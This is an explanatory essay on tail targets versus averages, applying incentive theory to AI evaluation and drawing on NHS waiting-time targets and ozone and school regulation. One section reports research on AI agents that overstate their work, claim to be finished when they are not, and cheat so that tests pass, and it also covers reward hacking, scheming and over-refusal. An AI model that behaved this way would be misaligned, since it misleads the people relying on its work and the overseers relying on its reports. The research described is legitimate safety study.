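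Measured tail failure rates are very noisy. If evaluators run a system 10,000 times and its failure rate is 20%, the standard error is 2% of that rate. If its failure rate is one in 10,000, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, so the variance relative to the rate is 2,500 times larger. Suppose evaluators reward proportional cuts in failures, and r × C × σ² is 0.01 for the ordinary measure and therefore 25 for the tail measure. The best reward is then 99% of its full value B for ordinary performance, but only about 4% for the tail. These figures are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed noise, but a customer who paid full price for a good tail score would mostly be rewarding luck.

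The result changes when tasks compete for the same effort. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)).

C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If the measure is perfect (σ₁² = 0), B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks were independent. If the unmeasured task is also twice as valuable (B₂ = 2), the best reward falls to zero. If instead the tasks help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5 and B₂ back at 1, the best reward rises to 1.5. A precise benchmark score may therefore deserve little weight when improving it draws effort away from an unmeasured tail, and extra weight when the work also makes the tail safer.

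Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor for repairs. The owner can see whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and in the example the job is worth nothing without them. The best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. But this result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks. That assumption fits AI companies poorly, because customers already pay them for ordinary performance and an evaluator can't remove that reward.

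Two other remedies in the paper apply better to AI development. An employer can restrict competing activities when it can't measure performance well, and it can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, an AI company might have a release rule that a high benchmark score can't override, and a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on product metrics.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents. This fits the theory, but it concerns how firms organise work and doesn't show how far effort shifts under a bad target. Hospitals, schools and banks with published targets provide more direct tests.

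In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) characterizes a performance measure by how far it pulls effort in the wrong direction and how noisy it is. A success rate has little noise but doesn't measure how severe the failures are. A tail failure rate tracks severe harm more closely, but it is much noisier and leaves out everyday performance. Running more tests reduces the noise in both measures but doesn't supply the information that either one leaves out.

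The same economics can also apply during training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis to the AI system instead of a worker. A developer that trains for a good overall result can still end up with a model that does well only on what the training process scored.

### When developers know the test

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models developers who specialise in the tasks that an evaluator is known to use. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks, and the developer then builds the model that it expects to score best. The model really does improve on the tested tasks, without the developer cheating or seeing the answers in advance. But if the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some of the tasks society cares about, it can't guarantee that the highest-scoring model is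 the best one for society.

The paper's remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random. The developer then does best by preparing for each task according to how likely it thinks the evaluator is to draw it. If those beliefs match the tasks' importance to society, the developer's best choice is also the best choice for society.

Choosing the loss at random would also work in the effort model. Suppose an evaluator can measure only one of the two losses, and tosses a coin to decide which one after the developer has finished. The developer's expected loss is half the total loss, so it chooses a = 7 and b = 3, the best split.

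A score from a single task is very noisy, though, and drawing more tasks gradually shows the developer what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss to society is proportional to m / (m + F), where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen the evaluator draw and F is the number of tasks that exist. If 400 tasks exist, this fraction reaches 34% after a year of drawing four a week and 81% after a year of drawing 32 a week. The larger draw does make each weekly score about 2.8 times as precise if the evaluator draws from a large pool.

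Truong and colleagues tested this by fitting a model with eight underlying skills to the answers of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Their simulated evaluator knew only tasks that needed four of the skills. With a random draw, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome for society. With a fixed public test, the outcome stayed well short of that no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds of random draws, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never filled the gaps in its coverage, but rose and then fell if it did.

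No real developers took part. Developers prepare for skills the evaluator can't test because they don't know it can't test them, so the benefit could disappear if they found out. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit and that adding new ones is slow. HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Drawing tasks at random in proportion to use gives developers little reason to work on rare, severe failures. A developer would give a one-in-a-million situation about a millionth of the weight. An evaluator who wants developers to work on these failures has to draw dangerous situations more often than they occur.

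### Whether tail targets neglect most users

The case against tail targets is strongest for failures that most users will never encounter. Those users may see ordinary mistakes every day, and they will not notice any improvement from the time engineers spend on the rare failures.

Tail targets can also reward excessive caution, since a system that refuses every request has a tail failure rate of zero. Suppose 20,000 of a million requests touch on a risky subject, and 20 of those lead to severe harm. Refusing all 20,000 prevents the 20 harms but also turns away 19,980 requests that would have been fine, or 999 for each harm prevented. That is worthwhile if the harm is a death but not if it is an embarrassing answer, and the tail failure rate is the same in both cases.

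OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that this made it less useful to many users who had no such problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He defended the decision because the issue was serious, and said new tools would allow the company to relax most of the restrictions. His statement supports the claim that caution makes a system less useful to ordinary users, but he didn't say how many users were affected or how many the restrictions protected.

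Evaluators can answer the objection about caution by treating an unnecessary refusal as a failure with its own loss. Refusing risky requests then lowers one loss but raises another. Few refusals are severe enough to count towards a tail failure rate, so evaluators would have to report them separately or include them in a total. The objection about engineers' time is harder to answer in general, because in the effort model it is correct when T is large compared with R and wrong in the opposite case.

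### Whether averages hide most of the harm

A measured mean loss reflects the full size of a disaster only if the sample contains one. Suppose a system's ordinary mistakes waste an average of one minute per use, and one use in 100,000 causes a failure that wastes a million minutes. The rare failures raise the true mean from one minute per use to 11. A test of 1,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing them, in which case the measured mean would be about one minute.

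In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues for worst-case standards where a few losses are far larger than the rest. Average performance then doesn't capture what safety researchers need to know, and the 0.1% of cases a system failed are more informative than its 99.9% score. Navaie wants researchers to try to refute safety claims, and to demand stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse or harder to reverse. The Alignment Research Center argues that training usually aims at average-case performance, which can leave the probability of a catastrophic output largely uncontrolled.

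Navaie draws on aviation and nuclear power but doesn't propose copying aviation's numerical target for catastrophic failures. AI has no comparable accident records, its failure types are poorly defined, and conditions keep changing. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results (95% interval: 17% to 69%) and none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, so it is weak evidence about the field.

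Nobody can fully meet a worst-case standard. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. If regulators demanded proof that severe failures never occur, developers might make their systems refuse more requests, or run just enough adversarial tests to satisfy reviewers. Navaie instead asks for a research record that outsiders can check and dispute, without treating it as a certificate of safety.

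That is a sensible standard for evidence, but it doesn't show how a developer should divide its effort. The claim that rare failures dominate total harm is about R, and whether it is true can depend on very small probabilities. If the million-minute failure occurred once in 10 million uses instead of once in 100,000, it would add only 0.1 minutes to the mean, and ordinary mistakes would do ten times as much harm. A developer can't distinguish those two systems with a test of 1,000 uses.

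### Everyday misbehaviour as a warning sign

Someone who cares mainly about severe harm may still have reason to measure typical behaviour. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI agents often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated without making this clear. Greenblatt was mostly using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

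In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could run without waiting for one another. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed, because the code they covered hadn't changed.

Greenblatt suspects that, on tasks where quality is hard to check, training rewarded work that looked good to graders. The same flaw could eventually produce scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Companies also favour training methods whose models behave well in ordinary use, which could select for models that game their training but hide it elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise treats today's routine score-seeking as an early form of a more dangerous motivation.

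If everyday misbehaviour does predict severe misbehaviour, evaluators can track it with far fewer runs. Measuring a 5% cheating rate takes hundreds of runs, rather than the millions needed for severe misbehaviour. Publishing such rates may also change what developers do. They will improve their models' capabilities whether or not outsiders measure them, but how much a model flatters users or cheats depends more on its developer's priorities. A public ranking would give developers a reason to reduce flattery, because no company wants to be ranked worst.

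An AI company employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* accepted that the behaviour was real and more common than they had believed. But they thought it came from learned habits and was less frightening than the persistent harmful goals and deliberate subversion that researchers had feared. They argued that people who count flattery as bad news about alignment should count the absence of scheming as good news. Greenblatt partly agreed, but had already thought scheming unlikely at this level of capability, so its absence did little to change Greenblatt's view. In hindsight, Greenblatt tentatively guessed, the probability would have seemed to be about 2%.

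Experimental evidence is mixed on whether everyday and severe misbehaviour share a cause. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic finding that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks go on to misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained four open-weight models on programming problems deliberately left open to three kinds of cheating. When they described the cheats and told the models not to use them, the models still learned to cheat in most settings.

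The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One version of Olmo 7B, a small model, misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three other tests. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, changed very little after learning to cheat from the descriptions. In a variant where the models were first trained on documents about the cheats, two of the four became more misaligned before practising any cheating. A high rate of everyday cheating is therefore a good reason to look for severe failures, but a low rate is not strong evidence that there are none.

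Developers can game a published rate of everyday misbehaviour, as they can any other target. Redwood Research warns that AI companies already optimise the limited measures of alignment they have. Greenblatt put the chance at 70% that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on similarly demanding tasks, but expected them to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. Customers can't easily see failures on such tasks, so they put little pressure on developers to fix them. Evaluators who want everyday behaviour to serve as a warning should therefore include many tasks that are hard to check, even though each one takes more work to score.

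## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

Emergency departments in England have had a published tail target since 2004, and economists have estimated its effects on waits, treatment and deaths. The National Health Service (NHS) has a similar target for planned care, where it is easier to see how cutting the longest waits can lengthen the typical wait. Both are threshold targets, which measure only whether each patient's wait is within a set limit.

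### The four-hour limit

In 2000 the government announced a four-hour limit on emergency department waits, counting the whole time a patient spends in the department, including examination and treatment. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In November 2010 the government lowered the share to 95%, which means the 95th percentile of waits must be no more than four hours.

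According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), a hospital that fell below 95% in any week of 2011–12 paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the $140 it received on average for treating an emergency patient. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week would pay nothing if 50 of them stayed too long, and about $15,300 if 51 did. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were also likely to lose their jobs.

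Hospitals installed software that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors as the limit approached, for example by changing the colour of the screen. Most departments also employed people to watch the clock and tell doctors when a decision was due.

Hospital records show the target's effect on when patients left. The Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Gruber and colleagues found no such spike at a major US hospital.

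There are two reasons to doubt that the spike came mainly from staff writing down false times. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, even though a little more false recording would have spared them fines and bad publicity. Admissions just before four hours also rose by more than a change in recorded times could explain.

### Estimating waits without the target

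The economists had no comparison group, because there are no systematic records of waits from before 2004 and the target applied to every public hospital. They therefore used bunching estimation, which uses the parts of a distribution far from a threshold to estimate what the part near it would look like without the threshold. The method was first developed to study how people adjust their incomes around tax thresholds. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

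1. Sort the visits into ten-minute bins by length of wait, w, and count the patients in each bin.
2. Choose a window around four hours in which the target may have changed waits.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the bins outside the window: count = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w² + … + β₁₀w¹⁰.
4. Continue the curve across the window. This is the counterfactual, the estimated distribution without the target.
5. Move the upper end of the window until the surplus of patients before four hours equals the shortage after it.

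Gruber and colleagues set the lower end of the window at 180 minutes by eye and got the upper end, 400 minutes, from the fifth step. The effect on waits is the difference between the observed and counterfactual distributions.

Admissions and deaths need another step, because patients with long waits tend to be sicker. Hurrying some of them through raises the admission rate among patients who leave before four hours, even if doctors treat everyone exactly as they would have done anyway. The economists therefore calculated the rate that this reshuffling alone would produce:

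expected rate = ρ × R₁ + (1 − ρ) × R₂.

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving in the hour before the limit who would have left then anyway. R₁ is the admission rate for patients who would normally leave in that hour, and R₂ is the rate for those who would normally leave later. Suppose 800 patients leave in that hour, 600 of whom would have done so without the target, and the normal admission rates are 30% and 50%. The expected rate is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%. If the hospital admits 40%, the target has raised the admission rate by 5 percentage points.

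The method assumes that the target doesn't affect patients outside the window. This would be wrong if doctors left patients with quick problems waiting while they hurried someone who had been there for three and a half hours. Gruber and colleagues looked for signs of this. The limit is harder to meet when a department is busy, but the waits of severe cases relative to minor ones were much the same in busy and quiet periods. A build-up of patients near four hours did not particularly delay new arrivals who were likely to leave within three hours, though it did delay those likely to stay longer.

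The estimated effect on deaths depends on the assumption that the patients hospitals hurried through were no different from those who still stayed past four hours. The two groups did not differ significantly in age or ambulance arrival, though the hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women. But age, sex and ambulance arrival together explain only 6% of the variation in deaths, so these checks could easily miss a difference in how ill the patients were. If hospitals found it easier to hurry healthier patients, the method would overstate the number of lives saved.

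### Shorter waits, more admissions and fewer deaths

In the published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate that the target reduced the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. In the 2018 working paper, the estimate was 19 minutes, or 8%. The estimated reduction in deaths is 14% in both versions. The other figures here come from the working paper and IFS.

| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the target |
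|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter |
| Tests such as X-rays and scans | Up 4.6% |
| Chance of admission to hospital | Up 4.6 percentage points (12%) |
| Government payments for inpatient care | Up $126 per patient (5%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down 0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | Down 0.3 percentage points (3%) |

Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to avoid breaching the limit. Admitting a patient ended the measured wait, and the economists found no significant rise in procedures or in days spent in hospital. They call these admissions placeholders. Critics of threshold targets would expect this kind of gaming, and it cost the government money.

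Yet fewer patients died. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether faster care or the extra admissions explained the fall in deaths. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the target shortened waits most for the most dangerous conditions, which also had the largest falls in deaths, though their admissions rose no more than those for other conditions. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but waits and deaths fell about as much as at other times. Both comparisons suggest that faster care reduced deaths.

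The IFS adds that the benefit was largest for sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, and absent for several cancers, where a few minutes in an emergency department matter much less. This pattern is reassuring, although a 14% fall in deaths is still a large effect for a wait about 20 minutes shorter.

The IFS estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at about $43,000 per year of life, which is the extra $129 spent on each affected patient divided by the 0.3-percentage-point fall in the chance of dying within a year. This is slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 they give as the British benchmark for value for money.

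### What happened to the typical patient

The working paper estimates that the target reduced the average wait across all patients by 7 minutes, or 4%, so the tail target also improved the mean. But the method assumes that waits changed only for patients who would otherwise have stayed between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, so it attributes the whole reduction to them. The average patient stayed a little over two and a half hours, which is below that range. The study can assess whether the target helped or harmed patients with ordinary waits only through its indirect checks for neglect.

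Those checks slightly ease the concern that tail targets take effort away from most users. Doctors diverted effort to patients close to the limit, but mainly from other patients who were also likely to have long stays.

The estimate also leaves out any changes hospitals made to prepare for the target. It compares departments in 2011–13 with how the same departments, with the same staff and software, would have performed without the four-hour incentive. If hospitals hired staff and bought software because of the target, its full effect on waits could have been much larger, and so could its cost. The economists also did not test a different target, so a target for the mean wait, with the same fines, might have saved more lives or fewer.

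### The order of the queue

Planned care has a limit of 18 weeks from referral to the start of treatment. When the amount of treatment is fixed, a hospital can shorten its longest waits only by making other people wait longer.

Suppose six of every ten patients wait one week and four wait 11 weeks. If the clinic starts treating people strictly in turn, with the same capacity, everyone waits five weeks.

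| Wait in weeks | Six wait 1, four wait 11 | Strict turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 11 | 5 |

The mean wait stays the same because the weeks cut from some patients' waits are added to other patients' waits. The maximum falls by more than half, and the median rises fivefold.

*Why you should ignore median waiting times* (Findlay, 2011) used a similar example to criticise the Department of Health, which had stopped enforcing the 18-week limit and was monitoring median waits instead. Findlay pointed out that a rising median might mean that the list was getting longer or that hospitals were taking patients more fairly, and recommended monitoring the 90th or 95th percentile of waiting times among patients still waiting.

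Turn-taking can reduce or increase total harm, depending on how much each week of waiting harms each patient. If harm grows with the square of the wait, turn-taking cuts the ten patients' total harm from 490 to 250. If instead the six quick patients are urgent cases, and each week harms them ten times as much as it harms the others, turn-taking raises the total from 104 to 320. Findlay avoids this problem by keeping urgent patients at the front and applying turn-taking only to routine ones. None of the three measures in the table shows whether a hospital has done that.

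### Clustering at the 92% line

Since 2012, the standard has been that at least 92% of patients on a waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. Because it covers patients who are still waiting, not those treated that month, it affects which patients a hospital gains most by treating.

The IFS compares a patient who has waited 20 weeks with one who has waited 10. If a hospital has 100 people on its list, 92 of them under the limit, treating the 20-week patient leaves 92 of the remaining 99 under the limit, or 92.9%. Treating the 10-week patient instead leaves 91 of 99, or 91.9%, and the hospital misses the target. Yet the patients hospitals treat soonest are often those with the greatest medical need.

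*Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (Medical Xpress, 2023) reports a study of all 144 non-specialist acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's general hospitals, from January 2016 to September 2021. A large number of trusts had almost exactly 92% of patients within the 18-week limit, and far fewer were just above 92%. The researchers suggest that some trusts did the minimum needed to comply, while those far below 92% may have seen no point in trying. In emergency care, by contrast, Gruber and colleagues believe from interviews that hospitals tried each day to get as high a share of patients as they could within the time limit.

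The researchers conclude that trusts may choose patients based on the target instead of clinical need, which is plausible, although they did not investigate trusts' motives. The target does encourage trusts to treat people who have already passed 18 weeks, contrary to what the researchers say, because treating such a person removes a breach from the list, as the IFS example shows. But it gives trusts no reason to prefer someone who has waited 51 weeks to someone who has waited 19. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found a kink in the distribution of waiting times at 18 weeks, which suggests that hospitals schedule extra patients in the week before those patients reach the limit.

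### When enforcement weakened

Long and typical waits both fell under strict enforcement of the targets in the 2000s. According to Medical Xpress' *Has suspending targets changed waiting times?* (2011), economist John Appleby reported that the median inpatient wait had dropped from around 18 weeks in 2007 to about a month. IFS figures show the waiting list shrinking from 4 million to 2.5 million in 2007–08, so hospitals did more than change the order in which they treated people.

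The government suspended central enforcement of the 18-week target in 2010. By December of that year, the share of patients waiting longer than 18 weeks had risen by more than is usual for the season, but Appleby described the overall picture as mixed.

In 2016–17, the NHS removed the fine for missing the 92% standard, which provided a second natural test. Performance declined gradually, then fell sharply in the pandemic. England as a whole had already been missing the standard since September 2015, and the waiting list was growing, so the decline doesn't show that the fine had been holding waits down. Trusts continued to cluster at 92% until 2019–20, so the standard still influenced them for some time after the fine was removed.

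Nigel Edwards, then head of the Nuffield Trust, argued in an editorial on the clustering study that hospitals do best when they redesign their services in ways that meet the target as a by-product. Hospitals without the money or skills to do that, he argued, are more likely to overwork their staff or game the numbers. Of the four responses to a target, a shortage of resources makes fixing a shared cause harder and gaming the line more tempting.

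### Replacing the limit with a mean

In March 2019, NHS England proposed replacing the four-hour limit. *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*, from the King's Fund, a health think tank, explains that the main measure would become the mean time patients spent in the emergency department. Hospitals would also have targets for how quickly they assessed each patient and treated the most critically ill.

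The best argument for a mean is that it includes time waited beyond four hours. If a patient's wait grows from five hours to 12, the four-hour figure doesn't change, but the total used to calculate the mean rises by seven hours. A mean also has no cutoff, so a hospital gains nothing extra by admitting someone just before the four-hour mark. NHS England's *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards* (2019) adds that more people would find an average wait understandable and useful.

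However, a hospital could cancel out those 420 minutes by getting 42 other patients out ten minutes sooner. The King's Fund illustrates the problem with four different patterns of waiting that all have a mean of 173 minutes, the national figure for 2017–18. Everyone might wait 173 minutes, for example, or 90% might wait 100 minutes while the other 10% wait 830, almost 14 hours. The four-hour target would distinguish these two departments, since only the first would meet it.

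The King's Fund also valued the limit's simplicity. Patients can understand a promise of four hours, and staff know when they have to act. It suggested that reporting both average and long response times, as the ambulance service does, is better than relying mainly on a mean.

The IFS worried about the patients who had gained most from the limit. The proposed target for critically ill patients would cover conditions such as sepsis and stroke, but doctors often don't know at first which patients have these conditions. A limit for everyone also speeds up care for patients who have them but haven't yet been diagnosed.

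For planned care, the effect of using a mean wait depends on whose waits it covers. The Nuffield Trust expected hospitals to treat the longest waiters first, because they add most to the total. This is right if the mean covers people still waiting. If it covers people treated this month, a hospital could improve its figure at once by treating those who had just joined the list. The Nuffield Trust also noted that cutting unnecessary outpatient visits, which usually have shorter waits, could make a hospital's mean worse even if nobody waited any longer.

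Fourteen trusts tested the emergency measures from May 2019 to May 2023. NHS England monitored them on these measures instead of the four-hour standard to avoid contaminating the test, according to its *Impact of CRS on national AE timeseries* (2023). The first results included a small increase in the mean time for patients who were not admitted, but the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2019) warned that the test so far had been short and had taken place in summer.

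The trade magazine HSJ compared the summers of 2019 and 2022 and found that average waits for admitted patients rose by about two hours 40 minutes at the pilot trusts and by just over two hours elsewhere. This is weak evidence against using the mean as a target, because NHS England had not chosen the pilot trusts at random, the pilot trusts had started with shorter waits than average, and the pandemic came between the two summers.

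HSJ reported that ministers had effectively dropped the plan after NHS England had lobbied for it for three years. According to an HSJ analysis described in Patient Safety Learning's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es*, several of the best-performing trusts were meanwhile still treating a large share of patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit, although NHS England had largely stopped enforcing it.

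### Targets and performance in 2026

Both limits remain in force, but hospitals are far from meeting them.

| Measure | Full standard | Current goal | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients who leave within four hours | 95% | 82% in 2026–27, 85% by 2028–29 | 74.4% |
| People on the waiting list for less than 18 weeks | 92% | 92% by March 2029 | Almost 66% |

Patient Safety Learning and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine include the emergency goals in their summaries of NHS England's plan. The Royal College says the plan offers no meaningful way to reduce dangerous long waits. The September figures come from LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* and NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*.

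The longest emergency waits have worsened much more than performance against the four-hour target. The share of patients dealt with within four hours fell from 79.8% in December 2019, then the lowest on record, to 74.9% in 2025–26. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, published in September 2026, found that the share waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic. Those patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as patients who wait two hours, though this may be partly because they were more ill when they arrived.

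The size of this group depends heavily on when the wait is counted from. LBC's *More than 1.7m waited over 12 hours in A&E last year* reports the National Audit Office's estimate for 2025, an average of more than 140,000 patients a month, counted from arrival. The monthly statistics count only from the decision to admit, and show about 50,600 people waiting over 12 hours in September 2026.

In planned care, the NHS has added a second limit further out in the tail. Fewer than 1% of people on the list were supposed to be waiting over a year by March 2026, but at the end of August the figure was still about 1.5%. Reordering the queue would not be enough to meet the main standard, which requires 92% to be waiting under 18 weeks. In an IFS simulation, moving long waiters forward raised that share in mid-2029 from 74% to only 78%. To reach 92% through extra treatment alone, hospitals would have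 to increase the number of patients they treat by 4.9% a year, about twice their pre-pandemic rate.

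## Ozone limits, school proficiency, bank risk limits and manufacturing tolerances

English hospitals met the four-hour limit mainly by hurrying patients who were close to it. Other fields have used similar thresholds. US regulators judged counties by their worst hours of ozone, education authorities judged schools by how many pupils passed a test, bank regulators limited a quantile of losses, and manufacturers counted parts outside tolerance. Researchers have measured what happened to the typical case under the ozone and school rules. The main result for banks is theoretical, and the material on manufacturing consists of a formula and some anecdotes.

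### Ozone peaks

Ground-level ozone harms the lungs, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits it. Under the 1979 standard, a county was in breach if its second-highest hourly reading exceeded 120 parts per billion (ppb) (Adler and Severnini, 2023, *Timing Matters*). A county could therefore comply with readings of 119 ppb all year but be in breach with readings of 125 ppb on two days and clean air otherwise. Counties in breach had to plan how to comply, and those that kept failing could lose federal highway money.

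Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, which come partly from traffic and industry. On an average summer day, its concentration rises from about 20 ppb in the early morning to about 50 ppb in mid-afternoon. A factory that moves some of its emissions from midday to evening can therefore lower the peak without reducing its total emissions.

Henderson (1996), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation*, studied monitor readings from 1977 to 1987. When a county breached the ozone limit, local regulators did more, the air improved and some polluting industries left. But Henderson found that localities could also lower their extreme hourly readings without improving daily medians, by spreading economic activity over the day. This is the best-known evidence that a tail target can leave typical conditions unchanged.

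The working paper of the same name, Henderson (1995), estimates that ozone levels improved by 3% to 8% after a breach, depending on the measure. It also estimates that the number of heavily polluting plants grew by 7% to 9% in counties that reached three years of compliance. The rule therefore moved some pollution from dirty counties to cleaner ones, which harmed typical conditions in a way that no county's own peak reading would show.

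Henderson's estimates don't fit the claim about medians well. According to *Measuring the Effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on Ambient PM10* (Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe, 2009), Henderson's clearest estimate was an 8.1% fall in the median daily maximum for July, the peak on an ordinary summer day. The effects on the annual mean and the second-highest daily maximum were weak or not statistically significant. If counties had mainly gamed the rule, the second-highest reading should have improved most, but it is a noisy measure, so a real improvement would be easy to miss. Fiore et al. (1998) tracked ozone with medians and 90th percentiles because these are more robust than extremes.

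Adler and Severnini call the evidence on timing suggestive. They tested the mechanism at US time-zone borders. People on both sides leave for work at about the same local time, so those on the western side leave up to an hour later by the sun. In readings from 1980 to 2017 within 50 miles of a border, ozone between 6 and 10 a.m. averaged about 0.5 ppb higher on the western side, where morning emissions met stronger sunlight. Afternoon differences were not statistically significant. On days with air-quality alerts, the gap was more than 1 ppb for part of the morning.

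Timing affects ozone, but shifting a whole region's day by an hour changed ozone levels by only about 1% of a typical summer peak. This makes a large effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out Henderson's explanation, because a factory that moves work from midday to evening shifts it by more than an hour.

Peaks can also fall faster than medians without anyone rescheduling work. Simon, Reff and colleagues (2014), in *Ozone Trends Across the United States over a Period of Decreasing* NOx and VOC emissions, followed each day's highest eight-hour average at US monitoring sites from 1998 to 2013. Emissions of nitrogen oxides from human activity fell by about 40% between 2002 and 2011. Many sites showed no significant trend, but the others mostly followed this pattern:

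| Daily peak ozone, change per year | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | Down 1 to 2 ppb | Down 0.5 to 1 ppb |
| Median | Down 0.5 to 2 ppb | Up 0.1 to 1 ppb |
| 5th percentile | Mixed in cities, down in many rural areas | Up 0.1 to 1 ppb |

Chemistry explains much of this. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone near their source and help create it downwind, so cutting them lowers the highest readings but can raise the low ones in city centres. In the New York area, the summer median rose at the most urban monitor and fell downwind. Slides by Simon et al. (2018) show that monthly means rose at a monitor in Suffolk, New York, while the measures regulators use fell. The same chemistry could partly explain Henderson's pattern of lower extremes and unchanged medians.

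Median ozone readings also fell in summer, when ozone is highest. Emission cuts lowered both peak and typical readings. One of the programmes behind the cuts capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides in eastern states and let companies trade permits. Adler and Severnini cite an estimate that the programme reduced mean summer ozone by about 6%, and they found no meaningful change in when companies emitted. Every ton needed a permit regardless of the hour, so companies gained nothing by rescheduling emissions.

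EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (1997) replaced the hourly limit with an eight-hour limit of 80 ppb, applied to each year's fourth-highest daily maximum, averaged over three years. One hour at 130 ppb and seven at 70 average 77.5 ppb, so such a day would exceed only the old limit, while a day with eight hours at 100 ppb would exceed only the new one. The change made the target less noisy and made briefly lowering peak ozone less useful for meeting it, though the standard still sets a threshold in the tail of the distribution.

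Cleaning up only the dirtiest places is another way to neglect the typical case. Auffhammer and colleagues studied this for small airborne particles, known as PM10. A county was in breach if any one of its monitors exceeded the PM10 limit. Using data from 1,912 monitors from 1990 to 2005, they found no effect of a breach on concentrations at the average monitor in the county. But concentrations fell by 11% to 14% at monitors that had exceeded the annual limit the year before.

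The other monitors in those counties didn't get detectably worse. Their estimated change was 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre, with a standard error of 0.7, against a limit of 50. The gains at the dirtiest monitors are less certain than they look, because a monitor that has had an unusually bad year tends to improve anyway. Monitors over the limit improved by about as much in counties that regulators had not declared in breach. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute this to the threat of a declaration, but a return to normal after a bad year would produce a similar result.

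### Counting pupils above a line

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made US states test pupils in reading and mathematics and judge schools by the share who reached a set standard, called proficiency. Schools that kept missing their state's goals faced growing sanctions. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind by Design*, modelled how such a school would divide extra teaching among its pupils. It chooses the amount of help, e, for each pupil to minimise

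Ψ(Σ F(t − e − a)) + c × Σ e.

Here a is the pupil's ability, t is the pass mark and c is the cost of a unit of help. Test scores contain random error, so F gives the chance that the pupil fails. Ψ is the penalty for the expected number of failures, and it rises more steeply as that number increases. The school helps a pupil only if the help reduces the chance of failing by enough to justify its cost.

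Suppose the pass mark is 60, random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and extra teaching adds 5 points to any pupil's expected score. For a pupil expected to score 58, the chance of passing rises from 42% to 62%. For one expected to score 35, it rises from 0.6% to 2.3%, and for one expected to score 85, from 99.4% to 99.9%. All three would learn the same amount, but teaching the first would raise the school's expected pass rate more than ten times as much as teaching either of the others.

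Neal and Schanzenbach tested this in Chicago, where the state test had carried little weight until the new law raised the stakes in 2002.

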